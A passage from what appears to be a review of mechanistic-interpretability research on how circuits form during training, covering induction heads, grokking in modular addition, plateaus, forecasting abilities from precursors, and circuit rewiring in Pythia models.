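Singh and colleagues concluded that the drop comes mainly from three sub-circuits that depend on one another: the previous-token step, matching (comparing the query with the keys) and copying (carrying the label to the output). Most earlier work had overlooked copying because it seemed easy. The small plateau that remained when copying was clamped fits this conclusion, since the other two sub-circuits still had to develop together.

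The case is weaker for the previous-token step than for the others, because none of these clamps left it as the only step to learn. Clamping it also made the rest of the task easier, since the researchers supplied its output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.

The sub-circuits also explain why some versions of the task take longer. When Singh and colleagues used more characters, the drop came later, and matching took longer to learn on its own but copying did not. When they used more labels, only copying took longer. Both changes caused delays in a network with only the previous-token step clamped, so that experiment could not separate the causes.

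Clamping shows that networks learn copying, for example, smoothly when everything else already works, but this may not hold in an ordinary run. To check, the researchers took checkpoints from ordinary training and corrected each one's attention to the labels, so that any remaining errors came from copying. Measured this way, copying also improved suddenly. This fits the slow-then-fast account and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the parts grow steadily and only look abrupt because the score is all-or-nothing.

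### Which part comes first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the previous-token head formed last, even though it is in the earlier layer. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that also had to recall labels from a list. They proved that if all the weights start at zero, only 19 independent numbers change during training, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of these became large, one each for copying, matching and the previous-token step.

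They then analysed a network in which only those three numbers could change. Copying always came first because, before any training, attention is spread evenly over the context, and that average already contains a trace of the correct label. Copying it to the output therefore lowers the loss a little. Matching came next, because the untrained first layer also passes on a faint trace of the item that belongs to each label. Once copying and matching worked, the previous-token step had a strong gradient and formed quickly.

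For a list of N items and labels, the time until copying forms grows in proportion to N, and the time until the whole circuit forms in proportion to N². Doubling a long list would make the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and items that have nothing in common, so it explains the order in which the parts form better than it predicts the timing in a language model.

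### Timing and steepness in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing directly. They trained small language models on a billion tokens each, varying the number of passages in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in a passage, C. Induction heads started to form after about

573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

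steps. Model size did not improve the prediction, although the models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion weights. For Pythia, which used batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, the formula puts the start near step 390.

Induction heads started to form after fewer steps when passages were longer, which seems to contradict the N² result. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer passages make the right token harder to find, but also provide more tokens per step and more repeated pairs of tokens to learn from. In ordinary text, the last two effects seem to outweigh the first.

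When fewer passages contained repeated pairs, the heads started to form at about the same time but strengthened more slowly. When passages were 16 tokens or shorter, the heads did not form at all. The rise became gradually flatter as the data got less repetitive, which is easier to explain by parts that reinforce one another than by a switch between two states.

The choice of score had a smaller effect. Accuracy at completing repeated sequences, an all-or-nothing score, rose slightly later than the heads' attention scores. But the attention scores and the average rank of the right token also changed quickly, so the use of an all-or-nothing score does not alone explain the jump.

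Another possible cause is a batch of unusually helpful text arriving at the right moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this by estimating which training examples contributed most to induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed in a short window. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also helped the heads form when the researchers moved them into that window, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the window's examples.

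The researchers call this pattern "steady accumulation". The model's exposure to useful text accumulated steadily, while its induction score still rose sharply. The result rules out a burst of special data as the cause of the sharp rise, but it is not evidence that the circuit grew steadily.

### The first circuit and the last

Most of these experiments stop soon after the heads form. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three public models to the end of training. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to the others on average.

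Pythia's strongest induction head showed no preference for the right token at step 256. That preference, measured as a ratio, was about 4 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, the next checkpoint in the study. This agrees with the predicted start near step 390, but most of the rise happened between those last two checkpoints, so its shape is unknown.

Most of the final circuit was identifiable early in training. Two of the three final heads had passed the cut-off by 6 billion tokens in Pythia (about 2% of training) and by 10 billion in OLMo (about 0.3%). OLMoE's four-head circuit reached a similar point at 41 billion tokens (0.8%).

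That counts only the heads that lasted. Xu also compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end. The Jaccard similarity was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, so about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. OLMo's figure was low only because more heads passed later. Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest early heads. The ratios for OLMoE's top two fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

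The circuits have only three or four heads, so a single change has a large effect on the similarity, and Xu had only one training run of each model. But the pattern held when Xu moved the cut-off from 30 to 100, with the similarity staying between 0.2 and 0.5.

Some of the heads that dropped out had really stopped contributing. When Pythia's circuit first formed, ablating the heads that would later drop out cut accuracy on a test of random repeated tokens by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, ablating them made almost no difference.

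Other heads had changed function within the same circuit. The OLMoE head whose ratio fell from 156 to 1 ended up attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Ablating it at the end of training still cut accuracy by 3.1 points, a large effect given that accuracy was only about 4 or 5% by then. Xu concluded that the cut-off missed heads that help locate the repetition without copying anything. The circuit therefore changed less than the similarity suggests, at least in OLMoE.

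### Attention sinks form separately

Many heads in trained language models attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Xu counted a head as a sink if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as strongly as to the others, and tracked the share of heads that met this threshold.

The share rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In Pythia it was 11% at 6 billion tokens, 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion. In OLMoE it was 4% at 20 billion, 42% at 104 billion, 70% at 838 billion and 76% at the end. But in OLMo it jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in the study, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. Because OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same kind of data, Xu suggests that the architecture affects the shape of the curve.

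Those two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. That gap is longer than all of OLMo's training before it and about half as long as Pythia's entire training. A steady rise across the gap would produce the same two numbers. The cut-off of 30 could also have made the jump look more abrupt.

More checkpoints might settle the question without new training. Xu describes the two checkpoints as adjacent published ones, but they are 70,000 steps apart, and Aoyama and colleagues say that OLMo models come with a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. If that is true of this version, someone could measure the heads' attention to the first token every 1,000 steps between the two.

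The data are better evidence that sinks and induction heads form at different times. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but less than a tenth of its heads were sinks at 117 billion. OLMoE had its first induction heads by 20 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 419 billion. In Pythia, sinks were already appearing at the checkpoint where the induction circuit was first clearly present, so it is unclear which started first.

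### Tasks that need several circuits

On some tasks, a network uses simpler methods before it forms an induction head. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to infer them from that sequence.

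Suppose a sequence contains only A and B, and so far B has followed A six times and A has followed A twice. If every probability of B following A was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that B will follow the next A is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. To find it, the network has to look up what came after each earlier A, which is what an induction head does. A cruder method is to count how often A and B appear in the whole sequence, ignoring their order.

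The networks first gave every symbol the same probability. They soon moved to the cruder method, kept using it through a long plateau, and then switched quickly to the better one. When each symbol depended on the two before it, a larger network went through four stages.

The cruder method, predicting from overall counts, seems to have delayed the better one. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that these counts carried no information, the networks learned faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The plateau therefore came partly from the data, and not just from the way learning in each part of the induction circuit depended on the other parts. In a simplified version of the network, the second layer moved towards its final form before the first did, as in Muşat and colleagues' analysis. The evidence for this order was less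 clear in the full transformer.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used a task that copying cannot solve. The network saw four items with their labels and had to label a fifth that was not among them. There were three possible labelling schemes, so it had to work out from the examples which scheme applied. A network with one head in each layer passed through three phases:

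- It ignored the examples and relied on memorised labels, with an accuracy of 30–40%.
- It used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
- It combined each item with its label and reached 100%.

The heads' attention patterns changed at each step. But a step in the circuit is not always visible in the accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues calculated how much the labels alone could help in a simpler version with two schemes. If there are K items, each with its own label, a network that uses only the labels should reach an accuracy of

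½ + 2/(K − 1).

With 8 items, the formula gives an accuracy of 79%, well above the 50% from guessing between the two schemes. With 32 items it gives only 56%, so a network that switched to this method would barely improve. Networks trained with just this circuit matched the formula closely.

With a second head in each layer, accuracy also rose smoothly instead of in steps. One head took on a pattern like that of the first phase. The other passed through the label-based pattern at around step 30,000, with no matching jump in accuracy, and ended up with the pattern of the last phase. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that large language models may undergo similar changes while their loss falls smoothly. However, the measures used to track these patterns record only where the heads attend, so they don't show how much each pattern contributed to the answers.

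Induction heads form suddenly compared with a whole training run, and the steep rise in their ability is not just a product of how it is scored or of a lucky batch of data. However, in the models where Olsson and colleagues first reported it, the rise took about as long as all the training before it. In small networks, the steepness mostly disappeared when researchers supplied the missing parts of the circuit, which favours slow-then-fast growth over a true transition. A true transition remains possible, because none of these experiments tested for hysteresis or checked whether the rise gets steeper in larger models. Only the ability's arrival is sudden, since some of the heads that provide it changed long afterwards.

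## Does a circuit grow unseen before the ability appears?

An ability can appear suddenly even if its circuit has been growing for a long time. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later gets new ones right. In between, its scores on both hardly change, so they don't show whether anything is changing inside the network.

### Addition on a circle

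In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but still failed on the rest, so it must have memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

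The team then worked out from the finished weights how the network adds. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these values into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as

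cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In the last step, each possible answer c gets the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, which is almost exactly one full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

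To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but its loss fell by 70% when they removed all the others. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

### Two losses that move early

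Because the team knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, quantities computed from a model's internals that change before or while an ability forms. Restricted loss, measured with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss, measured on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the output, rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit even for answers it had memorised.

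| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The test loss can change abruptly while the circuit grows steadily because the circuit and the memorised answers feed the same output. On a new pair, the memorised part only interferes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible answers. The memorised part shifts the log-odds towards the wrong one by 8 units, while the circuit's shift towards the right one grows by 1 unit every 1,000 epochs. After 5,000 epochs, the right answer has a probability of only 5%. Its climb from 10% to 90% then takes 4,400 epochs. If the memorised part starts shrinking by 3 units every 1,000 epochs when the climb begins,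 the climb takes only 1,100 epochs, although the circuit grows no faster.

In the real network, the memorised part shrinks because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The circuit handles the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it works, the penalty favours it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Barez and colleagues describe a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one.

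The hidden growth was somewhat uneven. Restricted loss began to fall faster at the start of cleanup, and the weights concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during that phase. The jump was also less abrupt than it looks on a plot of the whole run, because cleanup lasted about half as long as all the training before it.

These measures have a more serious weakness when used to warn of the jump in advance. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network and only then computed the losses for earlier epochs. They also write that they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

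### One algorithm or two

The method that Nanda and colleagues found is the Clock algorithm in the comparison by Zhong and colleagues. Their Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. For numbers added modulo 59, with w = 2πk/59, the two give an answer c these scores at one frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

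The extra factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs handled poorly by one can be handled by another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of their networks to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

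"The Clock and the Pizza" located the switch from Pizza to Clock by varying an attention setting between 0, where every position gets equal weight, and 1, where the network learns the weights. It scored each network on how little its confidence in the right answer depended on the difference between the two inputs, a − b, with higher scores meaning less dependence. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85. The switch was sharp, and it came at a higher setting in wider networks.

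Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that these are not two different algorithms. They grouped the neurons that use the same frequency and examined the shape that those neurons' inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. In both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, the shape was a flat disc, which is what adding two positions on a circle produces. None of the hundreds of trained networks had the shape that the Clock account predicts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that both kinds use one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it.

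The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 in the outputs still needs an explanation, but it may be a difference of degree within one family of solutions. If so, the sharp boundary is weaker evidence that algorithms change in jumps. The dispute barely affects the two progress measures, because they depend on which frequencies reach the output, not on how the hidden layer combines them.

### An internal structure that appears suddenly

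The inside of a network sometimes changes at least as abruptly as its behaviour. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammar. One head might link objects to their verbs, such as "door" to "opened" in "The old keys opened the door". Chen and colleagues read these links off the attention weights and counted how many were correct.

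In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The share of correct links rose sharply at the start of this fall, then levelled off. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, rose sharply only after that. The steep changes also appeared in continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. But the fall took about half as long as the training before it, much like cleanup in grokking.

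To test whether the ability depended on the structure, the team added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to grammatical links | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
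| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. Suppressing it during training gives better evidence for this than ablating heads in a finished model would. However, suppression also hurt performance on other language tasks, so general damage may account for some of the drop on BLiMP. The structure is clearly not enough by itself, since encouraging it did not improve grammar and made the loss much worse.

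The timing of the suppression mattered too. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models developed another way to use the context, with its own drop in loss. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the grammatical structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the benefit faded in longer runs. If they lifted it much later, the sharp rise in correct links never happened. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. So a circuit's formation can depend on what else has already formed, as well as on how developed its own parts are.

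### What improves during a plateau

Grokking requires a fixed set of examples that a network can memorise. Plateaus also occur when every batch is new. Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for hidden progress in that setting in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on short sequences of numbers. The model had to copy the first number and then add each later number to the one before it, modulo 17. For 3, 5, 16, the correct output is 3, 8, 4.

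During the plateau, the network already had a partial solution. It copied the first number correctly, but most of its other outputs were repetitions. Within about 50 steps, some 80% of outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations had also collapsed, with vectors at different output positions pointing in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction). Other tasks had different partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, for example, the network first learned whether the total would have an extra leading digit.

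Gopalani and Hu tracked progress by measuring the share of attention that went to the positions the task requires. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, it grew noticeably while the loss barely fell.

They then intervened on attention to test whether it was holding the network back. Multiplying the weight on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau and reduced the collapse, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both. When the network started with its final attention pattern, the other parts learned quickly, without a noticeable plateau. Starting with the final MLP block or token representations made little difference. This fits the clamping experiments on induction heads, where supplying missing sub-circuits also made learning smoother.

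Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in language models. They had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights generate eight tokens after each of 100 science questions. The similarity between positions started at 0.4 to 0.65 across models and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers repeated a single token. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu checked for repetition and collapse but not attention, because nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text. The results therefore do not show that hidden progress came before any particular ability in a language model.

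### All or nothing

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that the decisive step is not gradual at all. On this account, a circuit with one part missing earns nothing, so training cannot add the last parts one at a time. They have to fall into place together by chance, and until then the network waits. Dong gives the rate at which a circuit forms as

N × ν × σ × e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, ν is how often training produces a new arrangement, and σ is how strongly the data favour the ability. K is the number of parts that must come together, β is the penalty for each, and D is the rate at which unfinished circuits fall apart. Every extra part multiplies the expected wait by e^β.

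Dong first tested this on a task where partial knowledge doesn't help. The network receives a row of bits and must output whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If it uses all but one of the relevant bits, it still has a 50% chance of being wrong. A five-part circuit that already had two parts took a median of 5,412 steps to form, not much longer than the 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit starting from nothing. The wait seemed to depend on the number of missing parts rather than the size of the circuit, but both figures are uncertain by thousands of steps.

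For language models, the main evidence comes from ablation. Dong examined seven abilities, including verb agreement and copying, in three Pythia models at checkpoints soon after each ability appeared. In 32 cases, the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. If the necessary heads had contributed equal shares, between 50% and 83% should have remained, but all 32 cases fell below that. Only 22 passed a stricter test, set in advance, that no more than 25% remain.

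The result is less decisive than it looks, partly because Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it badly damaged the ability, which made large drops likely. The 32 cases also come from just three models, so they are not independent. More importantly, a collapse after ablation does not show that the circuit formed in one chance event, because removing a whole part from a finished circuit does not test whether that part was already helping when it was half-formed. For example, when two weights must multiply to 1, setting either to zero makes the product zero, yet both weights can grow smoothly together.

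### Chance and deadlines

Dong derives the waiting times from a theory of rare escapes, which applies only if training is "mixing". Roughly, this means that training explores the states around the current one thoroughly enough that its earlier path no longer affects the odds of escape. Waiting would then be memoryless, so a network that had waited 5,000 steps would have the same expected wait ahead as one that had just started. Dong says that nobody has proved that transformer training is mixing. The waiting times looked memoryless in small networks on hard tasks, which is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. The ablation results do not depend on this assumption.

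Some of Dong's experiments come close to a test for hysteresis. Small networks first formed a circuit on data in which 25% of the signal was relevant, then continued training on data with a smaller relevant share. After 30,000 more steps, the circuit survived in all eight networks at a share of 2%, in five at 0.5%, in two at 0.1% and in none at zero. New circuits stopped forming reliably in about the same range, between 0.1% and 0.5%. If the limits for forming and keeping a circuit coincide, there is little sign of hysteresis. But formation at 0.5% sometimes took more than 80,000 steps, so the limit for forming a circuit is hard to determine.

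Dong also found that a network can lose the capacity to form a circuit without any visible sign. Dong trained Pythia-70M on ordinary text and, after varying delays, mixed in passages of repeated tokens, which teach induction. With no delay, induction appeared after about 500 steps. After a delay of 600 steps it took about 1,100, and after a delay of 3,600 it did not appear in the 4,400 steps that followed. The ordinary loss kept falling throughout. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the capacity in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy never did. Like Gopalani and Hu's interventions, this suggests that attention patterns are the bottleneck.

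### Do growing precursors and all-or-nothing circuits conflict?

In Dong's theory, parts that are useful by themselves form early, and the all-or-nothing rule applies only to the final joint step. A previous-token head may help a model predict ordinary text before any induction head exists, so its early growth doesn't contradict the theory. The two views differ over whether the final step is gradual progress driven by a very weak signal or happens only when training finds the solution by chance.

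A flat score can't show whether a circuit is growing unseen, because two weights trained to multiply to 1 also make progress while the loss hardly falls. Waiting times are more informative. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps after the previous-token head passed a fixed score, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. If the wait had the same chance of ending at every step and averaged 975 steps, about one run in ten would have finished within 103 steps and another one in ten would have taken more than 2,245. The observed range is much narrower, so the last stage looks like a steady process in these networks.

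Howe also trained ten networks on the same language without the repeated passages, and the previous-token head never formed. So the head was useful only for induction in that language, yet in the networks trained with the passages, it grew hundreds of steps before induction worked. The partial circuit must have reduced the loss at least slightly.

Dong's figures also support this for real models. In the task with odd and even counts, one more part made the wait more than 11 times as long. In Pythia, β is about 0.23, so one more part makes the wait only about 1.26 times as long. Dong accepts that real circuits do not form by blind search. Even the odd-or-even task does not necessarily require blind search. Dong cites work by Barak and colleagues in which large batches let training steadily amplify a faint signal that noise would hide in small batches.

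The two views are compatible for circuits whose early parts have some use, though they differ on how large a role chance still plays at the end. Howe's timings add to the evidence that induction circuits grow slowly and then quickly. All-or-nothing assembly remains plausible for abilities where an incomplete circuit gives no advantage, but ablating finished circuits cannot show which abilities those are.

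### Forecasting an ability from its precursor

Both Dong and Howe used the previous-token head to forecast induction. Dong found that induction reached its halfway score at 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head reached its own. For example, if the head reached its halfway score at step 800, induction would reach its own at about step 993. Dong set this ratio using five Pythia models, then used it to forecast induction in six others, with a median error of 5%. A forecast based on a single attention score from step 512, before induction was measurable, had a median error of 13%.

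All six of those models, like the first five, were from the Pythia family and used the same batch size and passage length. Those two settings largely determine when induction heads form, so repeating the earlier date might have worked almost as well. Dong also had to estimate the halfway points between checkpoints that were far apart. OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training text, provides better evidence, with a ratio of 1.244.

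Howe's test was harder because the 30 networks differed only in their seeds, so a forecast based on training settings would have been the same for all of them. The precursor ranked their arrival times almost perfectly. So did a rule based on the training loss, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new networks. The forecast interval contained the true arrival time in all 10 runs for a wider model and in 9 of 10 for a different artificial language.

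However, halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the 975-step gap about 2.3 times as long. The ratio stayed nearly constant, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe and Dong used different cut-offs, so the similarity between 1.19 and 1.24 may be partly a coincidence.

Howe checked for false alarms using networks that could not learn induction, because they had only one layer or their data had no repetition. In the first language, the previous-token head caused none. Howe then built a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in its own right. There, the head formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm every time. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same moment removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

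Grokking was harder to predict. In one collection of arithmetic networks, Howe found no rule that kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than others did just before they generalised. Real internal growth therefore doesn't always lead to generalisation.

Some researchers are looking for signals that do not require a known circuit. *ILDR* (2026) says that the overall size of the weights usually shifts only when grokking happens or afterwards, and proposes measuring how cleanly a network's internal activity separates the classes instead. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that the curvature of the loss in certain directions rises 600 to 1,600 steps before a network generalises. Such signals can mislead. Howe found that one general-purpose probe seemed to give 34,200 steps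 of warning, but in a follow-up it also went off in networks that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting the changes that Howe had made to the training.

Using a progress measure to predict a specific ability therefore requires a known mechanism, as in modular addition, or at least a known precursor, as in induction. Howe notes that most of the abilities that worry people have neither. Developers of the largest models also usually have only one training run. Without comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, they could not measure how often an alarm would be false. They might still use a signal that needs no known circuit to predict that something is about to change, but not which ability will appear.

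## Does the wiring keep changing after the behaviour has settled?

A circuit may keep changing after the model acquires the ability it supports. Xu found that some of the attention heads that first performed induction in Pythia and OLMoE later lost that role. Two other studies followed Pythia's circuits for different tasks throughout training, and in both, many parts of the circuits changed while the models' answers stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues emphasise the algorithm that stayed in place, while Yao and colleagues focus on how much the parts reorganised.

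### The indirect-object circuit

Tigges and colleagues note that earlier work had followed components in models trained on at most about 50 million tokens, where the components seemed to stay fixed once they had formed. Pythia's training is about 6,000 times as long. The team searched for circuits at every public checkpoint of the Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using four tasks. The models had to match a verb to its subject, choose "he" or "she" to fit a name, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the indirect-object task, they had to supply "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Once a model had begun to learn a task, it seldom got much worse at it. Only the smallest model declined markedly, on verb agreement.

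To find "Mary", a model can look for the name that has not been repeated. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John", because that name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information at the end of the text, where they make the next group of heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the probability of "John".

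The details of the circuit vary between models. Pythia-160m does the task without duplicate-token heads, which the larger models have. In GPT-2 small, where other researchers first described this circuit, copy-suppression heads pushed the model away from the right answer.

### Heads that lose their role

In pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training. The successor heads also changed. These heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", and help with the task about years. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost this role just as a head in layer 11 took it up more strongly. The model's performance on both tasks stayed level.

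Part of the suddenness may come from the scores. A head's name-mover score is the share of names that would be among the top five tokens if the head copied them. Even if the head's effect weakened steadily, many names could drop out of the top five at about the same time, making the score fall suddenly. The successor score is also all-or-nothing for each example, because the right item has to score higher than every other item on a list. These scores show which heads had a role and roughly when, but not how quickly they lost it.

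To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which changes the activity of some components and lets the change reach the output only through chosen later ones. At each checkpoint, they classified the heads by what they did at that point in training, then calculated how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm came from heads of the expected types. For example, if changing the S-inhibition heads had 6 units of effect on the name-mover heads and changing all the earlier heads had 10, the score for that step would be 60%. If another mechanism took over, the score would fall.

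Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the choice between the two names, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. None of these measures fell much in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, or shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the last step stayed the same. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, because a score of 50% leaves half of the effect to unclassified heads, and a change among those might not show. The test for the first step was also loose, since it counted a head as an induction or duplicate-token head if it scored above average for that behaviour. The team checked the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, which it chose because researchers already understood that task's circuit best.

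### Steadier circuits in larger models

Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit with its versions at earlier checkpoints. Circuits in larger models stayed more similar to their earlier versions, with fewer sharp drops in similarity. Those in the 70-million and 160-million-weight models fluctuated most. Even so, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" sometimes changed considerably late in training.

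Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and number of nodes ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks. This could explain some of their stability, because replacing the same number of nodes lowers Jaccard similarity less in a larger circuit. Replacing two nodes gives a similarity to the old circuit of 0.67 if the circuit has 10 nodes, but 0.92 if it has 50. This explanation is limited, because similarity would drop just as far if larger circuits replaced the same share of their nodes.

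Circuits became more similar to the final circuit as training went on, although nodes joined and left at every checkpoint. A weighted comparison of edges showed a smoother trend. Some of the apparent turnover may therefore come from weak components that repeatedly crossed the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

### Verb agreement in eleven training runs

Yao and colleagues looked more closely at one of these tasks, verb agreement, tracking single neurons as well as heads in one run of pythia-1b and ten runs of pythia-410m with different seeds. All the models had learned agreement by about step 2,000 of 143,000. Between then and the end of training, the median agreement gap in the pythia-410m runs rose only from 3.35 to 3.39, while median accuracy fell from 96.9% to 91.7%. In pythia-1b, the gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48, while accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

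The circuit changed much more. The table shows the three main heads in pythia-1b, where L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15. A head's score is either the share of the agreement gap that ablating the head removes or the share of the full shift that patching it produces, whichever is smaller. The last column gives the size of the neuron circuit at the subject.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Neurons |
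|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

The set of neurons shrank, mostly without adding new ones. Of the 83 neurons at step 5,000, 70 had been among the 555 at step 2,000, and 18 of the 21 at step 18,000 were still there at the end. The set shrank because a few neurons came to account for more of the effect. Neurons that dropped out may still have contributed a little.

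Among the heads, by contrast, one component replaced another. At step 2,000, L15 H7 and L15 H2 produced nearly all of the behaviour, and L13 H7 contributed little. By the end, L13 H7 produced most of it and L15 H7 almost none. This was rewiring, because the nodes and edges that produced the behaviour had changed.

The change was also gradual. L13 H7 overtook L15 H7 somewhere between steps 8,000 and 18,000, an interval longer than all the training before it. Even the steepest fall in the number of neurons, from 555 to 83, took 3,000 steps, longer than the 2,000 steps of training before it.

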